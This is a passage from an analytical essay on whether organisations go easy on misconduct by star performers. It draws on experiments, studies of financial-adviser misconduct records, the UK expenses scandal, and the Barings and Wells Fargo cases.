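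The researchers compared each player with himself at other times and allowed for his recent performance, so the result doesn't come simply from good players being rougher. But their list of controls doesn't include his ice time in those five earlier games. When a coach gives a player a bigger role, the player spends more time on the ice, has more chances to commit penalties, and will probably still have that role next week. Penalties and ice time would then rise together even if the coach disliked every penalty. With so many observations, even a small distortion would easily be statistically significant.

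An experiment by the same team avoids the problem. They told 224 people online that each would advise a team of four players who rolled dice and reported their own scores. The players on the highest-scoring team would win a prize, and the rules required honest reports. The players were fictional, and the researchers had made up the rolls. In one version the second player's scores looked honest, in another they were suspiciously high, and in the third the player reported a five on all fifteen rolls. Each adviser rated the players and chose one for a bonus round that counted double.

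| Player 2's reported rolls | Seen as breaking the rules (1–7) | Seen as committed (1–7) | Seen as a liability (1–7) | Chosen for the bonus round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, averaging 3.5 | 1.66 | 3.97 | 2.45 | 4% |
| Varied, averaging 5 | 3.86 | 5.55 | 2.90 | 81% |
| Five every time | 5.70 | 5.79 | 4.59 | 51% |

The two cheaters contributed the same number of points, so the fall from 81% to 51% must come from how blatant the cheating was. Advisers thought the blatant cheater was just as committed to the team's success as the subtle one, but considerably more of a liability.

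The rise from 4% to 81% is harder to interpret, because the cheat was also the team's top scorer. Wakeman and colleagues concede that financial gain is the simplest reason for preferring even the blatant cheat to an honest player. The 4% is also oddly low. An adviser picking at random from the four players would choose the second player 25% of the time, so something about the honest version must have put people off, which makes the contrast with the cheats look larger than it should.

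The dice game resembles Jett's case at Kidder more closely than the jewellery case does. The dice player, like Jett, was a top performer only because of the cheating, whereas Chris, in the jewellery case, was a good team leader who also stole. Advisers half suspected the cheating and chose the player anyway, at least until the pattern became too obvious to explain away.

### Prominent people who get a harsher verdict

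In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that high-status people build up credit with their group, which they can draw on for protection when they depart from its norms. Kakkar, Sivanathan and Gobel reviewed later tests of this idea in *Fall from Grace* and found the results inconclusive, with several suggesting the opposite.

*The higher they are, the harder they fall* (Fragale, Rosen and colleagues, 2009) reports two studies in which people judged identical acts by high-status and low-status wrongdoers. Participants thought the high-status wrongdoer had acted more intentionally and recommended a more severe punishment. One of the acts was underpaying tax, which could have been an honest mistake, but participants were more likely to attribute it to self-interest when the taxpayer had high status. Fragale later wondered whether the American public was making the same judgment of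 Brian Williams, the newsreader NBC suspended for six months over inaccurate statements about his experiences in Iraq.

A halo effect should have produced the opposite result. Perhaps people do think highly of the eminent person's ability, and infer that someone so able would not get a tax return wrong by accident. A high opinion that makes a star seem trustworthy before an offence can therefore make an innocent explanation less believable afterwards.

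The best evidence outside the laboratory that high-status people are punished more harshly comes from the British Parliament. In May 2009 the Daily Telegraph began publishing the leaked expense claims of every member of the House of Commons, which included horse manure, moat cleaning and interest on mortgages that no longer existed. Sir Thomas Legg, who led an official audit, then asked 54% of members to repay some money. *Falls from Grace and the Hazards of High Status* (Graffin, Bundy and colleagues, 2013) followed 644 members to see who was still in Parliament after the May 2010 election.

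The leak makes this an unusually good test because everyone's claims came out at once and the same auditors went through them all, so uneven checking could not skew the sample. Members with official honours, such as a knighthood or a CBE, had not made more improper claims than other members.

Honours did affect whether members of Parliament kept their seats. Members with honours were more likely than their colleagues to stay if they had to repay little or nothing, but more likely to leave if they had to repay a lot. At the 90th percentile of repayments, the estimated chance of leaving Parliament was 23% for a member without honours, 29% for one with letters after their name, and 36% for a knight or dame. The size of the repayment barely affected the prospects of members without honours, so the public's anger over improper claims seems to have fallen mainly on the few who had them.

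Only 42 members had honours, and only 14 of those had repayments large enough for their status to count against them. Leaving Parliament also included retiring, and a knight in his sixties with an embarrassing repayment might have chosen to retire. Graffin's team allowed for age and length of service, and a statistical check showed no sign that retirements and defeats had different causes. The pattern remained when they matched each honoured member with a similar one who had no honours.

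Newspaper coverage was part of the explanation. Knights and dames received 71% more coverage of their part in the scandal than members without honours, and members who received more coverage were more likely to leave. Party leaders and spokespeople received about 41% more coverage than other members, but a large repayment did them no more damage than it did anyone else. High rank alone therefore didn't make the same claims more damaging, except through the extra publicity.

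Graffin and colleagues also looked at what happened to celebrated American chief executives. Of 28 who had won five or more "CEO of the Year" awards, 8 were later dismissed, were indicted or led their company into bankruptcy, compared with 8 of 100 who had won none. These figures are suggestive at best, because the comparison isn't limited to executives who did the same thing, and those who won five awards had to stay in the job long enough to win them, which also gave them more time to fail.

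### What turns leniency into severity

How obvious the offence is seems to matter. According to Kakkar and colleagues, studies consistently find harsher punishment for high-status people when the offence is blatant, but mixed results when it is ambiguous. Wakeman's results with dice players fit this fairly well, since the obvious cheat lost much of the subtle cheat's advantage. But obviousness can't be the whole explanation, because managers still expected a star who charged $5,000 of jewellery to an employer to get a lighter punishment, and that offence isn't very ambiguous.

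Kakkar's team propose that punishment also depends on the kind of status a person has. People can gain status through dominance, by being assertive, controlling and intimidating, or through prestige, by being admired for their skill and their readiness to share it. In field data and laboratory experiments, observers punished dominant people more harshly than prestigious ones. They were more inclined to think dominant people had committed the offence intentionally, and less inclined to give them credit for past good character.

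Kakkar's team illustrate how differently such cases can end with two of President Obama's nominees in 2009, Tim Geithner and Tom Daschle. Both had failed to pay some of their taxes and called it a mistake, but Geithner became Treasury Secretary while Daschle had to withdraw. The theory implies that a company's most feared trader is likely to be punished more harshly than its most helpful engineer for the same offence. It is less informative about how either would be treated compared with an ordinary colleague, because the main comparison is between two kinds of high-status people.

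The studies that found leniency differ most strikingly from those that found severity in who judged the offender. The lenient judges were mostly managers, supervisors and teammates, who depend on the offender's work or share in its rewards. The severe ones were strangers reading about a tax return, newspaper readers and voters. A voter gains nothing from an MP's knighthood, whereas the hypothetical manager at the printing company would have lost a good part of a bonus by losing Chris. We would expect this difference if self-interest, conscious or not, caused much of the leniency.

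That comparison can't settle the matter because the studies differ in many other ways. An honour also differs from high output, and people may resent a title in a way that they don't resent a sales record. People can also favour stars without having a stake in them. Baseball umpires gave All-Stars extra strikes despite gaining nothing from them, although an umpire has to judge what happened, while a manager with a credit card statement already knows.

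If punishment does depend this much on who judges the offence, a star's boss will probably be lenient about conduct that the public would judge harshly. A manager who has quietly let a star off therefore has one more reason to keep the offence secret.

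## What do the records of financial advisers show?

A public register lists misconduct by financial advisers in the United States, so researchers can study how employers responded to real offences instead of asking managers what they would do. About half of advisers leave their firm within a year of having misconduct recorded. Highly rated advisers seem more likely to stay, but the evidence for that is much weaker than one might expect from such a large register.

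### The register and what it counts

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, runs BrokerCheck, a register that lists each adviser's employers, licences and disclosures. Disclosures include complaints, disciplinary actions and some personal financial troubles. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used BrokerCheck in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* to follow about 1.2 million people from 2005 to 2015, including all stockbrokers and most investment advisers.

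FINRA sorts disclosures into 23 types. A personal bankruptcy or a rejected complaint is poor evidence of wrongdoing, so Egan and colleagues counted only six types as misconduct. Later researchers have mostly adopted the same six.

| Disclosure type | What it records | Advisers receiving one in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Customer dispute, settled | A customer complained and received money | 0.317% |
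| Employment separation after allegations | The adviser resigned or the firm discharged them after an accusation | 0.183% |
| Regulatory, final | A regulator completed a formal case against the adviser | 0.096% |
| Criminal, final disposition | A conviction or guilty plea for a felony or certain lesser crimes | 0.025% |
| Customer dispute, award or judgment | Arbitrators or a court ruled for the customer | 0.017% |
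| Civil, final | A civil court case over investment activity ended against the adviser or in a settlement | 0.003% |

In a given year, 0.6% of advisers received at least one of these disclosures, and about 7% had one somewhere on their record. The most common specific complaints were about unsuitable investments, misrepresentation and unauthorized activity. The median payment to a customer was $40,000, and the mean was about $550,000.

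Some of these advisers may have done nothing wrong, since a firm may settle a weak complaint to avoid the higher cost of fighting it. A bigger limitation is that BrokerCheck, like other records of known offences, includes an offence only if somebody catches it, so it can't show whether firms check their stars less.

### What usually happens to offenders

Within a year of a misconduct disclosure, 48% of advisers had left their firm, compared with 19% of advisers without a recent disclosure. Of the offenders who left, 44% joined another firm within a year, not far below the 52% for other leavers. So out of every 100 offenders, about 52 stayed at their firm, 21 moved to another and 27 left the industry, at least for a while. About 9 in 100 advisers leave the industry in an ordinary year.

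Advisers with a past misconduct disclosure were about five times as likely as the average adviser to receive another in a given year. A single offence can produce complaints for a year or two, which may inflate that figure somewhat. But nine years after a disclosure, an adviser's chance of receiving another was still about 1.5% a year, compared with the usual 0.6%, and few disputes last that long.

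These figures describe advisers in general, not stars. They show that firms neither purge offenders nor ignore them, but a firm could match these averages while protecting its best earners or being especially hard on them. Egan and colleagues offer one rough comparison by performance. Offenders who kept their jobs brought in an average of $659,000 a year in revenue, while those who left brought in $607,000. Firms may have been protecting the higher earners, but the revenue figures date from 2016, after the departures, so those who left may have brought in less because they lost clients when they moved.

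### Tolerant firms and the people who leave them

Advisers with misconduct records are far more common at some firms than at others. In 2015 they made up almost 20% of advisers at Oppenheimer & Co., compared with about 3% at USAA Financial Advisors. Egan and colleagues found that advisers who changed firms after misconduct tended to join firms that had more offenders, were smaller and paid almost $15,000 a year less than the firms their former colleagues moved to. Firms with more misconduct were less likely to part with an adviser after a new offense and more likely to hire advisers who had committed misconduct at other firms.

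Egan's team suggest that such firms can survive because many customers never check the register. Misconduct was more common at firms serving retail customers, and in counties with more retirees and fewer college graduates.

This sorting makes star treatment harder to detect. If high earners tend to work at firms that tolerate misconduct by everybody, they will appear to get special treatment even if no firm favours them. The more careful analyses therefore compare advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year.

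Advisers with clean records add to the sorting by leaving firms where misconduct occurs. Gelman and Shoham, in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, studied the years 2004 to 2019 and found that 17.8% of clean advisers left after misconduct at their firm, compared with 15.3% otherwise. Advisers with a record barely reacted. The clean advisers who left tended to join firms with less misconduct. Clean advisers were more likely to leave when the firm had kept the offender than when the offender had gone, so tolerance itself seems to drive some of them away.

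Gelman and Shoham think these advisers are protecting their reputations, and they found a stronger reaction when the misconduct was nearby or the trade press had covered it. Part of the contrast with tainted colleagues may be that clean advisers can find another job more easily. A clean record is also imperfect evidence of honesty, because misconduct can go undetected, as it can with a lightly checked star. But if the pattern is real, a firm that keeps an offending star risks losing some of the people it most values.

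Some of the 27% who "left the industry" kept handling other people's money. Egan and colleagues took their employment histories from FINRA's register, but about 51,000 investment advisers register only with the SEC. About 12% of those had disclosures, almost the same as the 11% for advisers who register only with FINRA. States also license insurance agents separately. In BrokerCheck, an adviser who leaves brokerage after a complaint but keeps selling advice or insurance under another regulator therefore looks the same as one who has left finance altogether. A star with loyal clients can probably make such a move more easily than most.

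### How many offenders do firms really dismiss?

The claim that about half of offenders lose their jobs is partly circular. One of the six types of disclosure counted as misconduct, "employment separation after allegations", exists only because the adviser left, so including it guarantees a good part of the reported job losses.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2017), in *When Harry Fired Sally*, reported that 55% of female advisers left their firm after misconduct, compared with 46% of men, even though the men's offences cost more to settle and men were more likely to reoffend. The gap was smaller at firms with more women in management. Egan et al. concluded that managers more readily forgive people like themselves.

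Honda (2025), in *Financial Adviser Misconduct and Labor Market Penalties*, repeated the analysis for 2008 to 2018 and found a similar gap. Honda then separated the disclosures that record a departure from the other five types. About 17% of advisers in this sample left their firm each year. A disclosure of a departure raised that share by 75 percentage points, so nearly all of these advisers left. The other five types raised it by only 10 points, and the increase was the same for women and men. But non-white advisers left more often than white advisers after these five types of disclosure.

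Simple arithmetic supports Honda's explanation. Disclosures that record a departure make up about 30% of the total. If 30% of offenders face an increase of 75 points and 70% face an increase of 10, the average is 29.5 points, almost exactly the 29 that Honda found with all six types together. These disclosures make up 28% of the total among men and 41% among women, so the same calculation gives about 28 points for men and 37 for women. This 9-point difference is about as large as the gender gap that started the argument.

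The original paper also contained a sign of the problem. When Egan and colleagues looked only at offenders whose records gave a settlement amount, about 27% left within a year, not 48%. That is only about 8 points above the usual rate, close to Honda's 10.

However, removing the awkward disclosures creates a different problem. Egan and colleagues point out that the type of disclosure partly reflects how the firm punished the offence, so controlling for the type means controlling for the outcome. They controlled for the allegation instead, such as fraud or unauthorized trading, and the gender gap remained.

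Suppose two advisers each trade in a client's account without permission, and the firm finds out before the clients do. It fires one and keeps the other. The fired adviser gets a disclosure, but the other gets none of the six disclosures unless a client complains or a regulator or court steps in. A study will therefore miss the second adviser whether or not it counts the first adviser's disclosure, and leaving that disclosure out also hides the difference in treatment. Offenders whom a firm caught and quietly kept are the ones a study of star treatment would most need to count.

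Honda's 10 points are therefore best read as the response to offences that customers, regulators or courts exposed. They don't measure how firms treat offences they discover themselves.

Advisers who leave a firm may also have quit for a better job rather than been fired. In *Unlocking clients*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2021) tried to isolate dismissals by counting only departures followed by at least 90 days out of work, assuming that few people choose to be out of work that long. By this measure, misconduct makes very little difference, in absolute terms, to an adviser's chance of being fired.

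| Study | Misconduct counted | Departures counted | Usual yearly rate | Increase after misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | All six types | Any departure from the firm | 19% | 24 to 31 points |
| Honda | All six types | Any departure from the firm | 17% | 29 points |
| Honda | The five types that don't record a departure | Any departure from the firm | 17% | 10 points |
| Gurun and colleagues | All six types | Departures followed by 90 days out of work | 3% | 0.46 points |

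The last measure is probably too narrow. Its usual rate of 3% is well below the 9% of advisers who leave the industry in an ordinary year, so it seems to count only people who later joined another firm. If so, it excludes the most severely punished offenders, who never came back. It also excludes anyone who found a new job within three months, as a fired star with a long client list might easily do.

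### Do highly rated advisers keep their jobs?

The most direct test of star treatment in these records came out of the gender dispute. Egan and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that firms kept more men because the men were more productive. They obtained data from the company Meridian IQ on each adviser's revenue, client assets managed, and quality rating. In one version of the analysis, they let the effect of misconduct on an adviser's chance of leaving vary with each of these measures.

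The analysis uses the natural logarithms of assets and revenue, so each estimate describes the effect of multiplying assets or revenue by about 2.7. For assets, the estimated effect was a reduction of 0.77 percentage points, so doubling assets corresponds to a reduction of 0.77 × ln 2, or about 0.53 points. The table converts the revenue estimate in the same way and adds 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

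| Adviser's advantage | Change in the effect of misconduct on leaving, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High quality rating | −12.5 | −16.2 to −8.8 |
| Twice the client assets | −0.53 | −1.13 to +0.06 |
| Twice the revenue | +0.24 | −0.58 to +1.05 |

A high rating reduced the effect of misconduct on an adviser's chance of leaving by 12.5 points. This is a large reduction, since misconduct raised that chance by only about 9 points on average in this sample. If half of the offenders had high ratings, for example, the increase would be about 15 points for an offender without one and less than 3 points for an offender with one. Among advisers who had done nothing wrong, those with high ratings were also about 4 points less likely to leave, and the 12.5 points are in addition to this difference.

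Client assets mattered much less, and their effect was barely significant by the loosest conventional statistical standard. An adviser with ten times a colleague's client assets would have an advantage of about 1.8 points. Revenue made no detectable difference. Advisers with more assets normally bring in more revenue, so the two effects are hard to separate, and the revenue result mostly reflects differences between advisers who earn different amounts from the same assets.

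This pattern is odd if firms are protecting their income, because a manager who tolerates an offender for the money should care more about assets and revenue than about an outside company's opinion. The rating may reflect what managers value in an adviser better than either figure does. But it may also reflect good behaviour. Meridian IQ's formula is proprietary, and it is unclear whether the rating accounts for an adviser's disciplinary record. If it does, a high rating could mark the offenders whose misconduct was minor, and firms would have good reason to keep them.

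The timing is a further problem, because the rating is from July 2016 and the departures happened between 2005 and 2015. An adviser whose firm pushed her out in 2009 could have a poor rating in 2016 because of that departure. She could also have fewer assets because of it, since advisers usually leave some clients behind when they move. Some of the apparent protection may therefore exist because departures lowered advisers' ratings and assets, rather than the reverse.

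The sample also omits anyone whose misconduct ended their career before 2016, because Meridian IQ's data cover only advisers who were still active that year. Advisers in the sample left their firms at a rate of 10% a year, compared with 19% among all advisers. Of those who left, 93% in the sample found a new firm within a year, compared with 53% among all advisers. The omission could bias the star result in either direction. The sample leaves out some of the strongest evidence of favouritism if misconduct drove ordinary advisers out of the industry more often than stars, but it leaves out evidence against favouritism if rich stars tended to retire after a scandal.

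Egan and colleagues dealt with the survivor problem by collecting another year of records and relating departures in 2017 to misconduct and performance in 2016. Misconduct now raised the chance of leaving by 22 to 31 points instead of 9, which shows how much the survivor sample had understated the effect. Highly rated advisers were again about 4 points less likely to leave. But this analysis measured the rating's effect on advisers in general and did not test whether a high rating made a difference after misconduct, so the 12.5-point figure has not been confirmed in the better sample.

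Honda's objection applies here too. The star test used all six types of disclosure, and the type that records a departure raises the chance of leaving by 65 points more than the others do. If that difference held in the survivor sample, the whole 12.5-point advantage could arise if the share of such disclosures were only 19 points smaller among highly rated offenders. The share might be smaller because successful advisers have more customers and so draw more complaints, or because firms are reluctant to dismiss them, which is star treatment. This result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

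### Advisers in the national rankings

Another way to identify stars is to use a public ranking. In *Career Incentives, Risk-Taking, and Sorting Dynamics*, Honda (2025) matched the lists of top financial advisers that the magazine *Barron's* has published since 2004 with FINRA's records for 2000 to 2018. Honda counted any adviser who appeared on a list as a top adviser. This measure fits the definition of a star better than a single year's sales does, because a ranked adviser has both high performance and visibility.

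In a given year, top advisers were about four times as likely as others to have a customer dispute that ended in a settlement, and about five times as likely to have one that ended without a settlement. The difference was larger early in their careers, up to seven times. Yet Honda found that top advisers suffered lighter penalties in the job market after disciplinary events, and calls this "labour market shielding".

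Honda interprets the disputes as a sign that ambitious advisers take more risks. Top advisers may also have more disputes because they do more business. An adviser with four times as many clients would have four times as many disputes even if each client were equally likely to complain, and wealthy clients have more to gain from complaining. The disputes therefore don't prove that top advisers treat any particular client worse, but they do make it hard to argue that top advisers escape punishment because they seldom get into trouble.

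The way advisers are ranked weakens the finding about penalties. Rankings of this kind depend on compliance records as well as experience and client assets. More importantly, an adviser whose career ended after a dispute in 2003 could not appear on a list in 2010. Those who did appear must have survived any earlier trouble, so their early penalties will look light even if firms never gave them special treatment. Graffin's comparison of award-winning chief executives had a similar flaw. Penalties for disputes that arose after an adviser made the list are better evidence, because the adviser was already a star.

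### When clients can follow the adviser

A star adviser's bargaining power comes largely from clients who would follow the adviser to another firm. Firms used to protect themselves with contracts and lawsuits that stopped departing advisers from taking clients along. In 2004 three large brokerages agreed to stop suing one another over such departures. Their agreement, the Broker Protocol, lets an adviser who moves between member firms take client names and contact details. More than 1,500 firms joined at different times over the following years, so Gurun and colleagues could compare firms before and after they joined.

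Gurun and colleagues estimate that advisers who are free to take their clients bring about 40% of their client assets with them when they move. When 1% of a member firm's advisers left for other member firms, the firm's total client assets fell by about 0.8%. About half of that fall appeared only when both firms belonged to the protocol. Gurun and colleagues attribute that half to clients following their adviser, because other losses of business should not depend on whether the new employer had signed the protocol.

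Before a firm joined the protocol, misconduct raised an adviser's chance of leaving and then spending 90 days out of work by 0.46 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual rate. Joining cancelled this increase, but only in states that enforce non-compete agreements. In other states, firms already had less power to stop clients leaving. Misconduct also became more common after firms joined, by as much as 40% at firms with at least 100 advisers.

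These results bear on why firms are lenient. Signing a recruiting agreement changes how much a firm would lose by firing an adviser, but it gives managers no reason to think better of the adviser, as a halo effect would require. If discipline weakens when the firm signs, the likely cause is that managers are calculating the firm's losses, or at least that self-interest has biased their judgment.

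The fall in measured dismissals may have another explanation, though. The protocol makes an adviser with clients more attractive to other member firms, so a fired adviser may find work within 90 days and no longer count as fired. Firms could have kept dismissing offenders as often as before while the measured number fell. Comparing states doesn't rule this out, because the protocol would help fired advisers most in states where non-compete agreements had restricted them. Firms also chose when to join, and some small firms seem to have joined to poach advisers. A firm that badly wants to grow may become more forgiving of misconduct for that reason alone.

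The rise in misconduct is harder to explain by quick rehiring, and it was larger at small firms. Gurun and colleagues suggest that an adviser with many clients has more power at a small firm, because those clients make up more of its business. By the same logic, a manager would have more to fear from losing the best adviser at a firm with ten advisers than at one with ten thousand. But the estimates cover all advisers, so they do not show whether the protocol protected the biggest earners most.

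## What have managers said about deferring to stars?

Employment records show which advisers kept their jobs, but not what their managers were thinking. After a large enough scandal, investigators question the managers and may also find what they wrote before anyone knew the outcome. At the banks Barings and Wells Fargo, most senior managers seem to have sincerely believed in the star's results. They also knowingly tolerated something that kept bad news from reaching them, such as a missing control or an executive who would not hear criticism. How much they knew about the misconduct itself is more disputed.

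### Barings and Nick Leeson

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, the general manager of its Singapore futures business, lost £827 million on unauthorized trades. His bosses thought he was making large profits. According to *Not Just One Man*, an unsigned case study that draws on the official inquiry, Leeson reported a profit of £28.5 million for 1994 but lost £185 million. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, an analysis on a website about human error, puts the group's operating profit for that year at £37 million.

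The British inquiry published the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* in July 1995. The inquiry team wrote that Leeson "was perceived within Barings to be a star performer" (quoted in The Herald).

The inquiry team had trouble establishing who was supposed to supervise Leeson, the star trader. James Bax and Simon Jones, the senior managers in the region, both said they had not felt operationally responsible for him. His bosses in London were Ron Baker, who headed the financial products group, and Mary Walz, who headed its equity business. Walz said she thought a colleague in Tokyo was overseeing Leeson's daily trading, while the colleague said he assumed Walz was. The inquiry found that for the fifteen months before January 1995, no one in management accepted responsibility for what Leeson did.

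This muddle is a rival explanation for the missing checks, since it would have left a mediocre trader unsupervised too. But it doesn't explain why senior people were so incurious about the profits. Leeson's official job was to buy a futures contract on one exchange and sell the equivalent contract on another when their prices briefly differed. Such trades carry little risk, so they shouldn't earn much. Baker and Walz told the inquiry that they had put the profits down to good communication between offices and a large flow of client orders. Peter Baring, the chairman, had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman, said managers had discussed "in very general terms" whether the profits could last, asking "if we can do it, can't somebody else do it?"

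The question was a good one because richer rivals with bigger trading teams were not making this kind of money from the same simple trade, which was a reason to doubt that Barings was. Tuckey instead assumed the profits were real and wondered how to protect them from competitors. His account suggests that he believed in the profits, but he gave it after the collapse, when he had good reason to give that impression.

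Barings' internal audit of its Singapore office in the summer of 1994, before the collapse, is more useful. The auditors objected that Leeson both traded and ran the back office, which records and settles trades. They called this "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They wanted him to give up four duties, including signing cheques and supervising the back-office staff. Jones told them Leeson would do so immediately, but Leeson kept all four.

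The same auditors explained why the bank would not want to upset Leeson. As The Independent reported, they wrote that Barings could keep up its profitability if it retained him "as long as possible", and that losing him to a competitor would speed the erosion of the Singapore office's profits. This is close to the calculation that Justice and colleagues attribute to managers of stars. The auditors wrote it months before anyone in London knew about the losses, so hindsight can't have influenced it.

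However, this isn't evidence that anyone knowingly tolerated a fraud. Worrying that a rival might poach Leeson makes sense only for someone who believed his profits were real. The auditors also thought the bank could keep him and take away the four duties, but his managers let him keep them. They knowingly accepted that a basic check was missing, but nothing in the audit suggests they knew what the check would have found.

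Further warnings came in the last weeks, and *Not Just One Man* records how managers dealt with them.

| Date in 1995 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The Singapore exchange queried a shortfall of about $116 million in an account and asked for a written explanation | Jones let Leeson draft the reply and sent no copy to operational heads in London |
| 27 January | The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asked about Barings' large positions | Managers assumed that matching trades offset the positions |
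| Early February | The external auditors reported that $83 million apparently owed to the bank had not arrived | Managers did not reprimand Leeson, although one of the two explanations on offer was an unauthorized deal |

The first response is the hardest to defend, because a manager who trusts a trader's profits can still have someone else answer the exchange's questions about that trader's account.

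Less senior staff saw oddities too. London was sending Singapore large sums to cover deposits on trades, and Leeson's office usually said that exactly half was for clients and half for the bank. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, told the inquiry that this was too much of a coincidence and made him distrust the information, but he put it down to "poor book-keeping and sloppy treasury management". Brenda Granger, who managed futures settlements, remembered joking that they should send somebody's mother out to run the department, "since Nick is so busy now". Both found a harmless explanation for the discrepancy, much as the auditors in O'Donnell and Schultz's study tolerated figures that did not fit once they thought well of a client. Still, sloppy bookkeeping was a plausible explanation at a fast-growing branch, and Hawes did go to Singapore twice that February, partly because of the even splits.

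### The bonus question at Barings

Self-interest could also have discouraged questions. According to Human Factors 101, bonuses made up 75% of directors' pay, and about half of the bank's profits went into the bonus pool. At that rate, Leeson's reported profit for 1994 would have added roughly £14 million to the pool. Human Factors 101 infers a reluctance to challenge the star performer. A former insider quoted in Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed* described Leeson as a "blue-eyed boy who could do no wrong" and said his 1993 profits had shielded him from interference.

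The Independent's *Norris* reports that members of Parliament asked Peter Norris, the chief executive of the investment bank, whether the £1 million bonus he stood to receive in March 1995 had led him to miss what Leeson was doing. Norris said they were wrong if they were implying that it had affected how he conducted business. He may well have been sincere but, like Nisbett and Wilson's students, he was poorly placed to know what had influenced him.

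Whether Norris knew about the losses is a separate question, and one he could answer from direct knowledge. Two accountants appointed by the Singapore government, Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, ran a separate inquiry and concluded that Norris "clearly had an interest in concealing" the much larger losses in Leeson's secret account, The Independent reported. An MP questioning Norris cited passages implying that the inspectors did not believe his account, and points on which other witnesses had contradicted him. Norris denied having any inkling of Leeson's activities before the collapse.

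Having a reason to conceal something doesn't prove that a manager knew about it. The British inquiry put more weight on incompetence, blaming Leeson's unauthorized trading and "a failure of management and other internal controls of the most basic kind". The two accounts may also concern different periods. A manager could have believed in Leeson for two years, then started to suspect trouble in the final weeks and tried to keep it quiet.

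Ron Baker told MPs that what he considered a cover-up, starting around mid-January 1995, had made it much harder for him to do his job. According to The Independent, he accused his colleagues Jones and Bax of hiding the fact that Leeson had forged Baker's name. Baker was defending his own record at the time, and the accusation helped his case whether or not it was true.

An English court later judged three of the directors without settling what each had believed. The University of Zurich's *Directors' Duties*, a case study for law students, sets out the test that Mr Justice Jonathan Parker applied. Directors may trust the competence and integrity of the people below them "to a reasonable extent", but they must still supervise the work they have delegated. The judge found that nobody had objectively assessed Leeson's activities despite his unusually high reported profits. He banned Tuckey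 from company directorships for four years, Baker for six, and a third director, Anthony Gamby, for five.

Under that test, sincere belief in a star is no defence. The test is also a poor way to find out how sincere the belief was. The judge called Tuckey's slight supervision "non-management", and a director who has barely looked at a business can't have formed a very considered opinion of the person running it.

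The Bank of England, which supervised Barings, placed similar trust in the managers. The inquiry team found that this trust led it to rely more on their statements than it otherwise would have. It had also informally let Barings exceed the usual limit on concentrating its money in one place, 25% of capital, without setting a new limit, which the team called "an error of judgment". The supervisor trusted the managers, who trusted Leeson, and each level could feel reassured because the one below seemed satisfied, although nobody in London had properly tested his profits. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that managers, internal and external auditors, and several regulators failed to detect the trading for more than two years.

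A confused chain of command may have made deference easier at Barings, but deference can also happen under a clear one. At Kidder, Peabody, Joseph Jett had one obvious boss, Edward Cerullo, and still went largely unchecked.

### "The best banker in America"

At Wells Fargo, the star was an executive, Carrie Tolstedt, and people far below her committed most of the direct misconduct. She ran the Community Bank, the company's branch network, where employees under heavy pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers had not authorized. She reported to John Stumpf, the chief executive, until late 2015. The bank's independent directors hired a law firm, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors published the results as Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

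Stumpf left a long written record of his opinion of Tolstedt. In her 2009 performance review he wrote that she "knows the business cold – nothing gets by her" and called a management structure she devised a "stroke of genius". In 2013 he credited her leadership for the Community Bank's success, including "record cross-sell", meaning record sales of additional products to existing customers. One director recalled him telling the board she was the "best banker in America". He based this view partly on strong financial results and partly on good customer and staff survey scores.

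Stumpf told the board that she was controlling, and he understood that she could be inflexible and resist change. But for a long time he thought this was an advantage, because a conservative banker seemed less likely to make a hasty decision that would put the company at risk. This looks like the strong form of the halo effect, in which a good general impression changes how someone interprets a trait they can plainly see. Stumpf might have said the same of a banker with poor results, since caution is a real virtue in banking, but he could easily have called that banker stubborn instead.

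By late 2013 Stumpf also knew that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 employees a year, roughly 1% of its staff, for breaking sales rules. He took this as good news, reasoning that the other 99% were doing their jobs correctly. The Wells Fargo directors found no sign that he started a further inquiry in 2013 or 2014. In May 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney had sued the bank, he repeated the 1% figure in an email to Tim Sloan, a senior colleague who later succeeded him. He wrote that he really felt for Tolstedt and her team and that "this is not systemic."

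He mistakenly treated the share of staff caught as the share cheating. If the bank had caught one offender in ten each year, for example, dismissing 1% of the staff would have meant that 10% were breaking the rules. Another measure suggested a bigger problem. Consultants working for the directors calculated that the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Customers might leave a new account empty or nearly so for many reasons, but the proportion who did at least doubled while the bank's sales goals were getting harder to meet.

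The chief operational risk officer, who worked outside Tolstedt's division, shared Stumpf's confidence. She also thought 1,000 dismissals a year was low for a business of that size, considered the cheating a small, well-managed problem, and saw Tolstedt as averse to risk and quick to deal with trouble. But her agreement with Stumpf proves little, because both knew Tolstedt's reputation and depended on what Tolstedt's division chose to tell them. The division's own risk officer reported directly to Tolstedt and told one colleague that his reporting made the problem sound "so much worse than it is".

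Some of the evidence casts doubt on whether Stumpf deferred to Tolstedt out of innocent belief. He received many complaints about sales practices, but he or his assistants passed them to subordinates and did not follow up. In June 2015 he and another executive discussed by email how pay based purely on sales numbers could lead people to "cheat". That summer he challenged Tolstedt to try running the business without sales goals, but the goals stayed in place for another year. The directors also concluded that he accepted her flaws partly because of her ability to "drive results".

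Stumpf seems to have believed that the business was sound, while knowingly tolerating the way Tolstedt ran it. She disliked hearing negative information, and even senior people in her division were often afraid to disagree with her, which limited what Stumpf could learn about the rest of the business. The directors found that she and her risk officer had kept the number of dismissals from the board, probably to deal with the problem on their own terms rather than to encourage it. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice. A boss who excuses a star's resistance to bad news will hear less of it, and may take the silence as confirmation that he was right about the star.

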